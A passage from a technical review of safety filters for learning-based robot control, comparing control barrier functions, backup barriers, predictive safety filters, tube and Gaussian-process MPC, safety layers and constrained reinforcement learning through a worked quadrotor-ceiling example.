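Wang and colleagues state that the barrier condition holds for all states with probability 1 − δ, and give this probability as 95.5% for k = 2 and 99.7% for k = 3. But those percentages are the chance that a normal variable lies within the interval at a single state. Covering all states at once with the same confidence generally requires a larger k. The proof also assumes that the unknown error d(x) depends only on the state. The main error in their simulation comes from a wrong mass and grows with thrust, so the theorem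 does not strictly cover it, although the filter handled it well.

Brunke and colleagues give the same ranking in their review. The filter keeps a hard guarantee if a bound on the error is known, and it can have a probabilistic guarantee if the error is modeled statistically. If it has only a learned correction, it may certify an unsafe input.

### Thrust limits, walls and sampling

Even an exact model does not guarantee safety if the filter requires an input that the robot cannot produce. At the edge of the ceiling example's safe set, where ż = 2(1 − z), the condition requires a deceleration of 4(1 − z). The drone can brake at no more than 9.81 m/s², so this h is a valid CBF only within 2.45 m of the ceiling, which is sufficient in a room one metre high. But the benchmark's normalised actions limit thrust to within 10% of its hover value, and h is then valid only within 25 cm of the ceiling.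 A drone at 0.5 m rising at 1 m/s has h = 0 and would have to brake at 2 m/s², twice what that range permits. The quadratic program then has no solution, and the proof does not cover what the filter should do instead.

According to *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021), many implementations avoid the issue by assuming unlimited force or by treating velocity as the input. The paper describes this as workable at low speeds, where velocity changes little, but not for fast robots in general. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the issue for linear dynamics and linear barriers. It computes the region in which the safety constraints and actuator limits are compatible, finds the smallest gain that works, and identifies conflicts that no choice of gain can remove.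 The vertical drone belongs to this linear class, and the 2.45 m above is a small example of this calculation.

Wall constraints are harder to handle than ceiling constraints for the planar quadrotor because it cannot accelerate sideways while it is level. If a designer simply replaces height with horizontal position in the ceiling barrier, a level drone drifting quickly towards a wall may have no input that satisfies the barrier condition, even with unlimited thrust. The high-order theory excludes such cases by requiring that the input's effect is never zero. A usable wall barrier must therefore account for tilt.

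The proof also assumes that the filter updates the input continuously, whereas a real computer holds it between readings. In the ceiling example, the guarantee still holds at 50 Hz. If the filter applies the largest thrust it allows, the value of h after one step is 0.9584h + 0.0016(1 − z), which cannot be negative if the drone started in the safe set. At 2 Hz the guarantee fails. If the drone is exactly at the ceiling and falling at 1 m/s, the filter permits an upward acceleration of 4 m/s², and half a second later the drone is back at the ceiling, rising at 1 m/s. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, note that guarantees for held inputs require smooth dynamics and a fast enough control rate; the required rate depends on the robot.

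### Searching for a valid barrier

With two state variables a designer can find h by hand. For larger systems there are two established computational methods.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* treats safety as a game between the controller and the disturbance. For each starting state it computes V(x), the smallest safety margin that ever occurs if the controller plays as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible. The safe set is V(x) ≥ 0, and no larger safe set exists for the assumed disturbances. For a drone rising in still air,

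V = 1 − z − ż²/(2g),

so V ≥ 0 is exactly the stopping rule. Fisac and colleagues used this kind of analysis for their quadrotor near the ground. Brunke and colleagues describe the corresponding filter, which leaves the policy alone inside the set and switches to the best safe action at its edge.

V is hard to compute because doing so normally requires a grid over all states. With 100 grid points per variable, the vertical drone needs 10,000 points and the planar quadrotor a trillion. Chen and colleagues put the practical limit at four state variables, while Hsu and colleagues put it at six. Some extensions handle more variables under additional assumptions, and Brunke and colleagues cite one for a ten-dimensional quadrotor tracking problem.

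*Sum-of-squares programming* avoids the grid by searching for h among polynomials. A polynomial that is a sum of squares, such as x² + (x − y)², is never negative. Ames and colleagues require h to be negative wherever the constraint fails and some known controller to satisfy the CBF condition, and they express both requirements as conditions that certain polynomials be sums of squares. Software can check these conditions efficiently when the unknowns enter linearly. Here the unknown h multiplies another unknown polynomial, so the usual procedure alternates between them, solving for one while holding the other fixed. Researchers have used this method to find barriers for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. The dynamics must be polynomial, so a designer must first approximate or rewrite the sines and cosines in a quadrotor's dynamics. Chen and colleagues also report that the method scales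 poorly.

### Backup control barrier functions

Backup CBFs avoid the search by using a fallback controller, such as an emergency stop, and a small set of states known to be safe indefinitely, such as standing still in free space. The designer supplies both. At each step, the filter simulates the fallback controller from the current state. The state counts as safe if the simulated robot reaches the small set within a time T without breaking a constraint. The barrier h(x) is the smallest of the constraint margins along the simulated path and the margin for ending in the small set.

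Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting set is control-invariant. If the fallback can save the robot now, it can still do so after the robot has followed it for an instant. They also prove that the quadratic program always has a solution within the input limits, which a hand-picked h does not ensure. The fallback action is always one such solution, because while the robot follows the fallback, the rest of the simulated path stays the same and none of the margins along it shrink.

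For any other input, the filter needs a matrix describing how a small change in the present state would alter the simulated future. It computes this matrix along with the simulation. The matrix has 36 entries for the planar quadrotor and 144 for a robot with twelve state variables. The constraints are then linear in u again. There is one for every moment of the simulated path, but in practice the filter checks a finite number. Chen and colleagues use the smoothness of the dynamics to bound the error between the checked moments. *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023) also builds a barrier from a simulated fallback, and includes a proof that the fallback keeps the state in a safe set at a series of sample times.

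In the ceiling example, let the fallback switch the rotors off until the drone stops rising, and then hover. Chen and colleagues work through an equivalent system, and the barrier is again the stopping rule, h = 1 − z − ż²/(2g). Its rate of change while the drone rises is

ḣ = −żT/(mg).

With α(h) = γh, the filter allows a thrust of at most mgγh/ż. This barrier is much less sensitive to the mass, because the permitted thrust approaches zero as h does, whatever mass the model uses. If the real drone is 20% lighter, the filter only ensures ḣ ≥ −1.25γh instead of ḣ ≥ −γh, but h still cannot become negative, and the drone stays below the ceiling. Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish errors that vanish at the edge of the safe set, which leave the set invariant, from errors that persist there. The 0.49 m overshoot therefore came from the earlier choice of h, not from barrier functions in general.

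Mass errors matter more when the filter has to keep the drone from hitting the floor. To stop a fall, the drone has to use its full thrust of 0.53 N, and the resulting deceleration depends on its mass. The 27 g drone falling at 2 m/s stops within 0.20 m, but one that is 20% heavier needs 0.31 m. A filter that simulates the fallback with the 27 g mass would let the heavier drone hit the floor. The designer can instead simulate the heaviest drone, which makes the filter more cautious, or estimate the mass during the flight. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) takes the second approach. Its constraint includes a running estimate of the unknown parameters, and these may multiply the input, as a mass error does.

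The size of the safe set depends on the fallback. If the drone brakes by halving its hover thrust instead of switching the rotors off, its stopping distance doubles and the set shrinks. Chen and colleagues find that a good fallback often gives a set close to the largest possible one. Yun and colleagues object that the method only moves the difficulty from finding a safe set to designing a fallback, and that simple linear controllers typically recover only a small part of the largest set. They train the fallback with reinforcement learning, while predictive safety filters replace it with a plan recomputed at every step.

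## Proofs for model predictive control and predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter replans at every step, computing a short sequence of inputs that brings the system to a safe state. It takes both the planning problem and the safety proof from model predictive control (MPC).

### Model predictive control, step by step

An MPC controller repeats four operations at every time step:

1. It reads the current state.
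2. It uses the nominal model to predict the next H states for a candidate sequence of H inputs.
3. It searches for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost among those that satisfy every constraint.
4. It applies the first input of that sequence.

The number H is the *horizon*. At 50 Hz, a horizon of 20 steps covers 0.4 s. After each step, the controller reads the state and solves the problem again, so each new plan starts from the robot's measured state rather than the state the previous plan predicted.

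An MPC controller with a short horizon can find a plan that satisfies its constraints even when a collision is already unavoidable. Suppose a controller with a horizon of five steps (0.1 s) flies the 27 g drone under the 1 m ceiling, and the drone is at 0.74 m, rising at 3 m/s. A five-step plan that respects the ceiling still exists, because with the rotors off the drone is at 0.99 m after 0.1 s. But it is then still rising at 2 m/s, and no thrust can keep it below 1 m.

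To rule this out, the plan has to end in a *terminal set*, a control-invariant set within the constraints with a known controller for staying in it. For the vertical drone, this can be all states in which the drone is at rest at or below the ceiling, because hover thrust keeps it there indefinitely. For other robots, *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) suggests a neighbourhood of a stable steady state, or any conservative set of states with a known safe controller.

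### The filter's optimisation problem

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, turned MPC into a safety filter. They kept the model, the constraints and the terminal set, and replaced the cost with the distance between the input the policy proposes, u_π, and the input the filter applies. In its basic form, the filter solves

minimise ‖ū₀ − u_π‖² over the inputs ū₀, …, ū_{H−1}

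subject to

x̄₀ = x,

x̄ᵢ₊₁ = f̄(x̄ᵢ, ūᵢ) for i = 0, …, H − 1,

c(x̄ᵢ, ūᵢ) ≤ −mᵢ for i = 0, …, H − 1,

x̄_H ∈ X_f.

Here x is the measured state, x̄ᵢ the state predicted i steps ahead and X_f the terminal set. The margins mᵢ tighten the constraints to allow for model error. If the model is exact, the margins are zero. Otherwise, the terminal set has to shrink too.

Only the first input appears in the objective. The other H − 1 inputs just have to exist, and the robot normally doesn't carry them out. If the policy proposes a thrust after which the drone can still stop in time, the filter passes it on unchanged, even if stopping would require switching off the rotors, which the policy would never do.

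The safe set is the set of states from which this problem has a solution. Running the solver from a state tests whether that state is in the set, so the set does not have to be computed in advance. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use this test to reject unsafe starting states before a training episode.

### Recursive feasibility

The filter is useful only if it does not steer the robot into a state where no plan exists. This property is called *recursive feasibility* in MPC theory, and it means that if the problem has a solution now, it has one at every later step. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) gives the standard proof in a few lines, assuming an exact model.

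Suppose the filter has found a plan ū₀, ū₁, …, ū_{H−1} at time k, with predicted states x̄₀, …, x̄_H. It applies ū₀. Because the model is exact, the robot arrives at x̄₁. Now consider the sequence

ū₁, ū₂, …, ū_{H−1}, π_f(x̄_H),

which drops the input already used and appends one input from the terminal controller π_f. The first H − 1 inputs take the robot through the remaining states of the old plan, which satisfied all the constraints. The old plan ended in X_f, and by definition π_f keeps the robot in X_f for one more step without breaking a constraint. The new sequence is therefore a valid plan at time k + 1. The same argument applies at k + 2 and at every later step, and since each plan satisfies the constraints at its first step, the robot always does.

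The solver may well find a different plan that corrects the policy less. The proof only shows that the set of valid plans is never empty. It also assumes that a valid plan exists at the start, so the theorem does not cover a drone at 0.8 m that is already rising at 2.5 m/s, which has no valid plan.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's linear filter can also work without an invariant terminal set. It only needs a safe controller for every state in X_f, even if that controller temporarily takes the robot out of the set. The planning problem may then become infeasible. If it does, the filter executes the rest of the last valid plan and then switches to the safe controller. The same method helps when a solver runs out of time. *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves that, for a robot without disturbances, the stored plan covers up to H consecutive steps,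 after which the robot is in the terminal set. A controller with a 20-step horizon at 50 Hz could thus miss its deadline for 0.4 s without losing the guarantee.

### The ceiling example

At a height of 0.8 m, the drone is 0.2 m below the ceiling. With its rotors off, it loses 0.196 m/s of upward speed per step, so it can stop in time from at most about 1.98 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes about 0.2 s, which is ten full steps and part of an eleventh. A predictive filter that plans 11 steps ahead therefore permits a speed of 1.98 m/s at this height, while the barrier h = 2(1 − z) − ż permits only 0.4 m/s.

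A predictive filter with a 20-step horizon first intervenes against the bad policy at the same command as the filter based on the stopping rule, but the predictive filter's designer did not need to know that rule. The solver found the braking manoeuvre from the equations of motion, the thrust limits and the fact that a hovering drone can keep hovering.

Much of this advantage disappears if the horizon is too short. Five steps of braking remove at most 0.98 m/s, so if every plan must end at rest within five steps, the drone is never allowed to rise faster than that, even when the ceiling is far away. At the floor of the room, the stopping rule permits 4.4 m/s, but stopping from that speed takes 23 steps. Braking takes even longer with weak rotors. If thrust can vary by only 10% around hover, as with the benchmark's normalised actions, the drone at 0.8 m can stop from at most 0.63 m/s, and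 stopping takes 32 steps.

A larger terminal set can compensate for a short horizon, and a barrier function that is far too cautious to serve as a filter on its own can still define such a set. For example, the designer could use the set h ≥ 0 from the hand-made barrier, which the CBF condition already makes invariant. A five-step plan then only has to slow the drone to ż ≤ 2(1 − z) instead of stopping it, which raises the permitted speed at 0.8 m from 0.98 to 1.23 m/s.

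Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, name short horizons and model uncertainty as the main causes of unnecessary interventions. Enlarging the terminal set during operation is one remedy for a short horizon. For a linear model with convex constraints, the average of two valid plans is a valid plan for the average of their starting states. The filter can therefore add the states of its earlier plans, and all states between them, to the terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested this with a 10-step horizon on a simulated mass on a spring. After 115 steps, the enlarged set covered a significant part of the state space.

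### Computation before and during flight

Before the flight, the designer of a predictive filter needs to find only a small terminal set, which is often easier than finding a barrier function for the whole safe set. Didier and colleagues demonstrate their method on examples with up to 16 state variables, far more than a grid-based method can handle. The designer can also change a constraint between two time steps, because the solver reads the formulas again at each step. The proof still holds after such a change only if the old plan also satisfies the new constraint. For example, lowering the ceiling by half a metre above a fast-climbing drone can leave the solver with no feasible plan.

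A predictive filter needs more computation in flight than a CBF filter. For the planar quadrotor, a CBF filter solves for two thrusts, while a predictive filter with a horizon of 20 steps solves for 40 thrusts and the 120 numbers that describe the predicted states, and must finish within the 20 ms control step. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that the problem is a quadratic program if the dynamics and constraints are linear. For nonlinear dynamics it is nonconvex, so the solver may settle on a valid plan that corrects the policy more than necessary, which reduces performance. It may also find no plan although one exists, which is harmless as long as the filter has stored its last valid plan.

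Some methods fall between the two designs. *Model predictive shielding* simulates a fixed backup policy instead of optimising a plan, which takes less computation but doesn't allow a new fallback at every step. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) starts from a cautious barrier function with a backup controller and uses prediction to enlarge its safe set. Earlier versions required smooth equations, but this one covers systems that follow different linear equations in different regions of the state space, as well as constraints with corners.

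### Tubes around the plan

The shifting proof fails if the robot does not reach x̄₁. In the ceiling example, if an updraught raises the drone's speed at 0.8 m from 1.98 to 1.99 m/s, even full braking takes it 2 mm over the limit, and the solver finds no feasible plan. The optimiser tends to plan right up to the constraints, which leaves little margin for error. In *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019), Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues note that ordinary MPC often tolerates small errors without modification, but that with hard state constraints this tolerance can be arbitrarily small or absent.

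*Tube MPC* restores the proof if the designer knows the bounded error set W. For a linear model, the real robot follows

xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ + wₖ, with wₖ ∈ W,

while the plan follows the same equation without w. The controller applies the planned input plus a correction for the distance between the robot and the plan:

u = ū + K(x − x̄).

Subtracting one equation from the other gives the dynamics of the error e = x − x̄,

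eₖ₊₁ = (A + BK) eₖ + wₖ.

If the gain K makes this equation stable, there is a bounded set Ω that the error cannot leave. Placing Ω around every state of the plan forms a tube that contains the real trajectory.

The filter then tightens its constraints so that planned states remain within the limits when any error in Ω is added, and it reserves part of the input range for the corrections K(x − x̄). The plan may start at any x̄₀ whose difference from the measured state lies in Ω, and the filter compares the policy's proposal with the corrected input. One step later, the robot is somewhere in the tube around x̄₁. The filter can start its next plan at x̄₁, shift the old inputs and append the terminal controller as before. Because the new plan can continue from the old prediction and the error stays in Ω, the hard guarantee holds again.

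The input reserve matters for the drone because a plan that brakes with the rotors off leaves no way to brake harder if the drone turns out to be moving too fast. Holding back 10% of hover thrust for corrections reduces planned braking from 9.81 to 8.83 m/s². This lowers the permitted speed at 0.8 m from 1.98 to 1.88 m/s, before any margin on the height.

### How the margin grows with the error

The size of the tube depends on how quickly the feedback removes errors. Suppose it shrinks the distance to the plan by a factor of 0.8 per step, and each step adds a new error of at most w̄. The largest possible error after i steps then follows

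eᵢ₊₁ = 0.8 eᵢ + w̄, so eᵢ = w̄ (1 − 0.8ⁱ)/(1 − 0.8).

It never exceeds 5w̄, however long the robot runs. The table gives the required margin for two error bounds, which are close to the values that Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) measured for *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* on a simulated cart-pole and a real quadrotor.

| Steps ahead | Margin for w̄ = 0.0014 | Margin for w̄ = 0.045 |
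|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0014 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.0047 | 0.151 |
| 10 | 0.0062 | 0.201 |
| 20 | 0.0069 | 0.222 |
| no limit | 0.0070 | 0.225 |

If these numbers were heights in metres, a long plan under the 1 m ceiling would have to stay below 0.993 m in one case and 0.775 m in the other. With the larger bound, a drone hovering at 0.8 m could not plan to stay there, because by the tenth step the margin exceeds its 0.2 m distance from the ceiling. With the same bound, no long plan would exist in a space less than 0.45 m high with limits above and below.

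Without feedback, the margins would be far larger. The lean of a falling pole doubles every 0.17 s, which is growth of about 8% per step at 50 Hz. If each step adds an error of 0.0014 and errors grow at this rate, the total reaches 0.068 after 20 steps, ten times the margin with feedback. A stronger gain K would shrink the errors faster, but corrections would then need a larger share of the available input.

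The growing margins in the table also give a second version of the shifting proof, in which every plan starts at the measured state. Suppose the first step introduces an error of w̄. If the robot steers back towards the old plan, the error shrinks to 0.8ⁱ w̄ after another i steps. At that point the old plan had a margin of eᵢ₊₁ = eᵢ + 0.8ⁱ w̄. Subtracting the remaining error leaves eᵢ, the margin the new plan needs there.

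*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) uses margins of this form for nonlinear robots. Its filter requires that some feedback law can drive the robot towards any nearby planned trajectory at a known rate, a property called *incremental stabilisability*. The filter never has to run this law, because replanning has the same effect. The terminal controller might not restore the full margin in one step, which leaves a gap in the argument at the end of the plan. If no full-length plan exists, the filter therefore plans with a horizon one step shorter, and shortens it again at the next step if necessary, until the robot reaches the terminal set.

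They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing up from hanging to upright without overshooting by more than 5°. Every 20-step plan had to end near the hanging position. After eight episodes, or 30 s, the pendulum reached the upright position without having broken any constraint. The same learning policy broke constraints without the filter. The margins were large, however. With their contraction rate of 0.99 for the squared distance and first margin of 2%, the formula tightens the limits by 38% at the end of the plan.

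Those parameters came from random simulations. The theorem proves that for every choice of margins there is some model error small enough for the guarantee to hold, but it does not give its size. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest reducing the permitted error until all simulated runs satisfy the constraints. This is a sensible way to design a filter, but it replaces part of the proof with a finite number of tests.

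### Where the error bound comes from

A single worst-case bound on model error for all states is often too conservative, since a quadrotor's model, for example, may be accurate near hover and poor at high speed. Köhler and colleagues let the bound depend on the state and input, and have the solver compute the size of the tube along with the plan. A route through a poorly modelled region then needs larger margins, so the solver avoids it if the limits are close. Their method summarises the nonlinear feedback law in a few constants, which keeps the extra computation moderate.

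The bound can also come from data. For their spring example, Wabersich and Zeilinger used a model with 20% errors in its parameters and fitted a tube to 600 measurements of the real system. They report a probability of 0.97 that the tube is valid for all possible errors. But the theorem behind this figure, from scenario optimisation, only limits the chance that a single new error violates the tube condition. About 30 errors could violate it in a run of 1,000 steps, so 0.97 is not the probability of a safe run, although not every violation would push the robot across a limit.

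Didier and colleagues reduce the uncertainty during operation while keeping the hard guarantee. They start with a set known to contain the true parameters and, after each measurement, remove the values that could not have produced it under any permitted disturbance. Because the set can only shrink, a plan that was safe for the larger set remains safe for the smaller one, and learning preserves recursive feasibility.

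### GP-MPC

*GP-MPC* replaces the worst-case bound with a Gaussian process that estimates the nominal model's error. The controller adds the estimate to its model and carries the uncertainty forward through the plan. If v̄ᵢ is the predicted speed i steps ahead and σᵢ its standard deviation, a speed limit becomes

|v̄ᵢ| + β σᵢ ≤ v_max,

where the designer chooses β. As in the CBF filter with a Gaussian process, the margin shrinks as data accumulate, so GP-MPC can be much less cautious than a tube built for the worst case.

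Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car that drives over unknown hills with a speed limit of 0.6 and has no measurements for part of the terrain. The car exceeds the limit with β = 0 but not with β = 2, where its more cautious driving raises the cost. Adding measurements from the unmeasured stretch lowers the cost again, still without violations.

The guarantee is at best probabilistic. For a single normally distributed prediction and a one-sided limit, β = 2 corresponds to a 97.7% probability of staying within the limit at one predicted step, not over a whole flight. Normally distributed errors are also unbounded, so they can exceed any finite margin. When one does, the shifted plan may no longer be valid, so the proof of recursive feasibility does not carry over.

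Even the 97.7% depends on *calibration*, whether the errors are as large as the Gaussian process predicts. If they are typically twice as large, the same margin covers only 84% of them, and violations become seven times as frequent. The uncertainty estimate depends on the *kernel*, a function the designer chooses to describe how smoothly the error varies between states. Schoellig and colleagues show that a badly chosen kernel can produce a wrong prediction with a narrow uncertainty band. This typically happens away from the data, where a safety margin matters most.

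A second problem arises when the controller chains its one-step predictions together. Many implementations treat the errors of successive steps as independent, so that they partly cancel, but errors caused by a wrong mass in the model add up. If the wrong mass adds the same velocity error s at each of 20 steps, the total error is 20s. Treating s as the standard deviation of 20 independent errors gives a total standard deviation of √20 s, or about 4.5s, so even a bound of four standard deviations, about 18s, would not cover the real error.

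Stricter versions construct a region that contains the true function for all states at once with a stated probability, and then use it like the bounded set W. Wabersich and Zeilinger point to such a result for their filter. Its main assumption is a limit on how irregular the unknown function can be relative to the kernel, which flight data alone cannot confirm. If the assumption holds, their theorem guarantees that, with the chosen probability, the robot satisfies all constraints at all times. According to Schoellig and colleagues, these regions are often hard to obtain or too conservative to be useful in practice.

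### Neural networks as models

Gaussian processes also become slow with large data sets, because the time to fit one grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of neural networks instead. Each network predicts the next state and the amount of random noise in it. Differences between the networks' predictions show where the model lacks data.

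Earlier filters with such models could accept unsafe plans, because the solver searches for any plan that satisfies the constraints and can find one that looks safe only because the model is wrong in that region. Frauenknecht and colleagues add a constraint that keeps the plan in the region where disagreement is small compared with the predicted noise. Within this region, they compute an ellipsoidal tube around the plan, including a bound on the error from linearising the networks, and prove that the tube contains every state the robot can reach.

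The proof assumes that, in the trusted region, the networks' average prediction is correct and the networks never underestimate the noise. These assumptions replace the kernel and the known error bound. They are plausible for large networks with plenty of data, and they allow predictive filters to be used on robots without usable equations. But agreement between networks is not evidence that they are right, because networks trained on the same data can share the same mistake. The experiments used a simplified version of the filter that the theorem does not fully cover, though it was much safer during training than earlier neural-network filters.

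### Softened constraints

All these filters can fail when errors fall outside their assumptions. If a gust pushes the robot out of the feasible set, for example, the solver returns no input. Many practical implementations therefore soften the state constraints with a penalised *slack variable* ξᵢ ≥ 0, which is the violation permitted at each step of the plan. Input limits stay hard because a motor cannot exceed them. If the terminal condition is also softened, the optimisation problem has a solution from every state.

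If the penalty contains only the squares of the slacks, a very small violation adds almost nothing to it, so the filter will let the drone rise slightly above the limit to stay closer to the policy's command, even when the drone could have stopped in time. A sufficiently large penalty on the slacks themselves prevents this. Schoellig and colleagues explain that in convex problems the softened filter then gives the same solution as the hard one whenever the hard one has a solution.

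With hard constraints, a plan is a certificate that the robot can stay safe. With soft constraints, the solver always returns a plan, but the certificate holds only if all the slacks are zero. An engineer who logs only the commands cannot tell whether it holds. Wabersich and Zeilinger also point out that the inputs from a simply softened filter may never bring the robot back into the feasible set, so a violation may not end.

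Their 2021 method adds this assurance. Before filtering the policy's command, it solves a separate optimisation problem to find the smallest slacks currently possible. In this problem, the constraints become slightly stricter towards the end of the plan, and a control barrier function replaces the terminal set. The weighted sum of these slacks is zero when the robot is safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the sum falls at each step when the robot is outside the safe set, so the robot returns to safety. The sum is also a control barrier function, which connects the two families of filters. The proof applies to a region around the safe set and assumes that the model is exact once the unexpected disturbance has passed.

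If a gust accelerates the drone upward to 2.1 m/s at a height of 0.8 m, the hard filter has no solution. The recovering filter switches the rotors off, and the drone rises 2.5 cm above the limit before coming back. This guarantee is useful if an operator has set the limit with some room to spare, but if the limit were a concrete ceiling, the drone would hit it at 0.7 m/s.

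## What is proved for safety layers and constrained reinforcement learning

Barrier filters and predictive filters start from equations of motion, whereas a *safety layer* learns from data how each action changes the constraints. Constrained reinforcement learning does not check individual actions and instead trains the policy to keep its expected cost within a limit. Researchers have proved theorems about both methods, but the theorems apply to a learned model or to an average over many flights, so they do not guarantee that a particular drone will avoid hitting the ceiling.

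### The safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted an agent to respect its limits throughout training without anyone writing down the robot's dynamics. They assume that the robot can measure how close it is to each limit. If cᵢ(x) is the value of constraint i in state x, which should be at most zero, the layer predicts its value one step later as

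cᵢ(xₖ₊₁) ≈ cᵢ(xₖ) + qᵢ(xₖ)ᵀuₖ.

The vector qᵢ(x) describes how strongly each component of the action affects the constraint in state x. A small neural network computes it from the state, and ten hidden neurons were enough for every task tested.

The network is trained before the agent, in a phase where the robot starts from random positions and takes random actions for 1,000 episodes. Each episode ends at a time limit or at the first violation. A least-squares fit then adjusts the network to match its predictions to the measured constraint values. These random actions do break limits, so a claim of zero violations can only refer to the training that follows. Dalal and colleagues compare ending episodes early to industrial practice, where a cautious backup controller takes over once the system reaches a conservative limit.

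Accurate predictions do not guarantee a good safety layer. When the robot repeated one random action for a whole episode instead of taking a new one at every step, the predictions fit the data better, but the safety layer worked less well because the data covered fewer situations.

During training and use, the layer takes the policy's proposed action u_π and solves

minimise ½‖u − u_π‖² subject to cᵢ(x) + qᵢ(x)ᵀu ≤ 0 for every i.

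This is a least-squares projection, the same kind of quadratic program that a CBF filter solves. If at most one constraint requires a correction, it has a closed form. For each constraint, compute

λᵢ = max(0, [cᵢ(x) + qᵢᵀu_π] / ‖qᵢ‖²),

pick the constraint j with the largest λ, and apply u = u_π − λⱼqⱼ. The calculation takes three lines of code. It is also differentiable almost everywhere, so the layer can sit on top of a policy network as its last stage.

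Dalal and colleagues prove that this formula gives the closest action that satisfies the learned constraints, provided such an action exists and only one constraint is active. In a corner, more than one constraint can be active. If both components of an action exceed their separate limits by 1, the formula corrects only one of them. Dalal and colleagues address this by merging constraints, for example by treating the distance to the nearest wall as a single signal.

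The proof does not cover the difference between the learned constraint and the real one. It also does not show that an admissible action will still exist at the next step, a guarantee that recursive feasibility provides for a predictive filter.

### Why one step is not enough

Suppose the 27 g drone is at 0.97 m, rising at 2 m/s, and the layer has a perfect one-step model. The next height is

0.97 + 0.04 + 0.0002a,

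where a is the vertical acceleration. At hover thrust the drone reaches 1.010 m. With the rotors off it reaches 1.008 m. The strongest correction available thus changes the next height by about 2 mm, when the layer would need 10 mm. The drone is going to break the limit whatever the layer does.

With the bad policy that always outputs 0.40 N, the layer passes the first 31 commands unchanged because each next height is still below 1 m. At the 32nd command, the closed form returns a thrust of −2.97 N, a downward pull of eleven times the drone's weight. The rotors can't pull downward, so they can only switch off, and the drone hits the ceiling at 3.0 m/s instead of 3.2 m/s. The filter based on the stopping rule intervenes earlier, at the 26th command.

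The safety layer fails because the set of states below the ceiling is not control-invariant. Looking only one step ahead does not by itself explain the failure, since a CBF filter does not plan ahead in flight either. If a designer replaced the height with the combined signal ż − 2(1 − z), taken from the hand-made barrier, the one-step projection would brake in time. But finding that signal requires the knowledge of the dynamics that the safety layer was meant to make unnecessary.

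Dalal and colleagues recognise that inertia is a problem, so they restrict the method to systems in which one or a few corrected actions suffice, and they tighten the limits to leave some slack. Under the 1 m ceiling, the bad policy would need about a third of a metre of slack, and a policy that used the full 0.53 N would need about half a metre. A fixed slack has to be large enough for the fastest approach, so it would also keep a slowly climbing drone out of the upper half of the room.

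Another weakness of the learned model is that its prediction formula makes every change from one step to the next proportional to the action, with no term for motion already under way. The formula suits one of their test systems, a ball whose velocity the agent sets directly. In the example above, if the drone's action is the thrust above or below hover and the policy commands 0.40 N, the formula fitted to symmetric random actions predicts 0.971 m, but the drone reaches 1.011 m. The layer still prevented all violations for their simulated spaceship, which also had inertia, but damping slowed the spaceship and the layer began correcting it at a distance of 5% of the corridor's width.

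### Constrained Markov decision processes

Constrained reinforcement learning can take later consequences into account, because the agent trains on the costs of whole trajectories. Its formal setting is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a probability for each transition, a reward and a distribution of starting states. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions C and a budget d for each. The problem is to

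maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵏ R(xₖ, uₖ)] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵏ C(xₖ, uₖ)] ≤ d.

The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. (It is unrelated to the γ in the barrier condition.)

A limit on average cost permits rare but long violations. In the ceiling example, with C = 1 for each step above the ceiling, d = 0.5 and no discount, a policy can spend one second (50 steps) above the ceiling in one flight out of a hundred, since its average cost is then 50/100 = 0.5. If the ceiling is solid and the flight ends on impact, each crash adds only 1 to the cost, so a policy that crashes on half its flights also meets the limit.

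The training algorithm may not detect the rare bad flight, because it estimates the expected cost from a batch of flights, and about 60% of batches of 50 contain no bad flight. The measured cost of such a batch is zero, so the agent appears to have room to take more risks.

Discounting weakens the budget further. With γ = 0.99, a violation after five seconds (250 steps) has a weight of only 0.08. If a drone rises above a virtual ceiling 10.6 seconds into every flight and stays above it, its discounted cost is just under 0.5.

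A designer can choose a different constraint. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists limits on the average cost per step, on the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold, and on the cost of each step. An average per step counts late violations as much as early ones, but over an unlimited run, any finite number of crashes has an average cost of zero.

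### Lagrangian methods and their oscillations

The simplest way to train under a budget is to turn the constraint into an adjustable penalty. A *Lagrangian method* trains the policy on the reward R − λC and updates the *multiplier* λ after each round:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)).

The penalty grows when the measured cost is above the budget and shrinks when it is below, at a speed set by the learning rate α. Any standard algorithm, such as PPO, can update the policy.

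With this rule the cost tends to swing around the budget before it settles. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) use control theory to explain why in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. It grows as long as the cost exceeds the budget, so it is largest when the cost returns to the budget. The excessive penalty then pushes the cost well below the budget. While the cost stays there, the penalty shrinks, eventually too far, and the violations return.

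A simplified model shows the same behaviour. Let y = J_C − d, and suppose training lowers y at a rate b(λ − λ*), where λ* is the multiplier that would hold the cost at the budget. Together with λ̇ = αy this gives

ÿ + αb y = 0,

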